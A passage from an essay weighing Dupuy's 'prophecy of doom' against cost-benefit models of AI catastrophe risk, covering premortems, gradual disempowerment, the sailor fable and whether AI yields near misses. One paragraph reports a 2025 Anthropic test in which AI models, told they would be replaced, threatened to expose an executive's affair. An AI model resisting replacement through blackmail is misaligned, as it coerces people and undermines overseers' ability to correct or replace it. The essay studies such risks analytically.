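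Dupuy's habit of looking back from the disaster is much more useful at an earlier stage, before anyone has a list of measures to compare. The American psychologist Gary Klein recommends a similar exercise for ordinary projects, which he calls a "premortem". Team members imagine that their project has failed, and each writes down why. The staff of an AI company could imagine that one of their systems escaped their control three years from now. One might write that a foreign agency had stolen the system, and another that managers had cut the last round of tests to beat a competitor. The company could then work out what it would cost to guard against each failure and start where its money would do the most good.

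This approach uses imagination to find dangers and cost-benefit analysis to choose among the remedies. It drops Dupuy's claim that the failure is necessary, since the staff only have to pretend for an afternoon that it is. But it keeps the part of his method that seems most practical, and it corrects a weakness of the economic models, which use one number to represent every way that AI might go wrong.

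### A catastrophe without a date

Some disasters happen gradually, not at a particular moment. Dupuy took the title of his 2022 essay from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang. He retells a revised history of Easter Island, in which rats that arrived with the first settlers destroyed the trees. The islanders lost their timber, and with it their canoes and deep-sea fishing, but they did not starve, because they could eat the rats. Dupuy disagrees with two archaeologists who call this a success story.

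*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, describes how AI could cause a slow disaster of this kind. Governments and companies have had to take some account of ordinary people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, governments and companies will need people less. People could then gradually lose their influence, even if no AI plots against them. Cappelen and colleagues also count a complete loss of human autonomy as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survives.

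Neither method handles a gradual loss of human power well. Jones's models represent catastrophe as a single event that kills everyone, so they leave out a decline in which people grow richer as they lose power. Each step of the decline may also pass a cost-benefit test. For example, a tax office saves money by replacing 50 clerks with an AI, but nobody can measure how much power citizens lose as a result. Dupuy's prophet can describe how the decline ends, but, as with climate change, there is no single accident to postpone.

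Looking back from the end does help in one way, because a person who imagines a country that no longer needs its citizens can see the combined effect of many sensible decisions, which an official who approves them one at a time cannot. To act on this, the country would have to set limits in advance. For example, parliament could require that a person remain able to overrule any AI that decides on taxes or benefits. It would still have to weigh the drawbacks of each limit against the protection it gives.

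Dupuy also warns that people may feel safest just before a disaster. He borrows a fable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot about a sailor in a foggy region of ponds, lakes and oceans. The sailor cannot see the far shore until he is within a day of it. The longer he sails without seeing land, the more reason he has to think that he is on an ocean and that the shore is still far away, so he has the most reason to think this just before the shore appears.

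The mathematics is correct for some probability distributions. Suppose the probability that a voyage lasts longer than *t* days is inversely proportional to the square of *t*. After ten days without land, the sailor can expect ten more, and after 20 days he can expect 20 more. The chance that he reaches the shore the next day also falls, from about 17 per cent after day 10 to about 9 per cent after day 20. His growing confidence is therefore justified on average, and he has no reason in the fable to be more afraid on day 20 than on day 10.

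Gan's scenario fits Dupuy's warning better. At full speed, the danger starts at about half a per cent a month. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, and another month at the final level would carry a 70 per cent risk. Someone who judged AI by its first year would think it fairly safe, but the later systems are much more powerful than the ones they had watched. An ordinary model of risk can represent this, and people can also use it to see that they should watch how capable the systems are becoming.

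### Whether AI offers near misses

In Dupuy's account of the nuclear age, near misses kept people from getting used to the danger. AI has produced alarming events, but it is hard to say whether any was a near miss. In 2025 the company Anthropic put AI models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional firm. When the models read that an executive planned to replace them, many threatened to reveal that he was having an affair. Anthropic published the results, so they could frighten the public, unlike the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which was kept secret.

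But the researchers had designed the situation to tempt the models, and nobody was in danger, so the test was more like a drill than a near miss. People who already feared AI could take it as a warning, while sceptics could say that the models were playing a part in a story. Everyone understands what would have followed if an officer had launched missiles in response to a nuclear false alarm, but there is no such agreement about what an AI would have done next.

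Slow disempowerment is even less likely to produce a near miss, because no single step comes close to catastrophe. A long run of safe releases may also wear down the public's attention. Bostrom warns that if people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, they will lose credibility. The prophet can then do little to keep the fear alive except repeat his warning. A regulator can instead ask companies to report every serious failure, as airlines do, including those that hurt nobody. Investigators can learn from these reports what nearly went wrong and how to fix it, even when the public has stopped paying attention.
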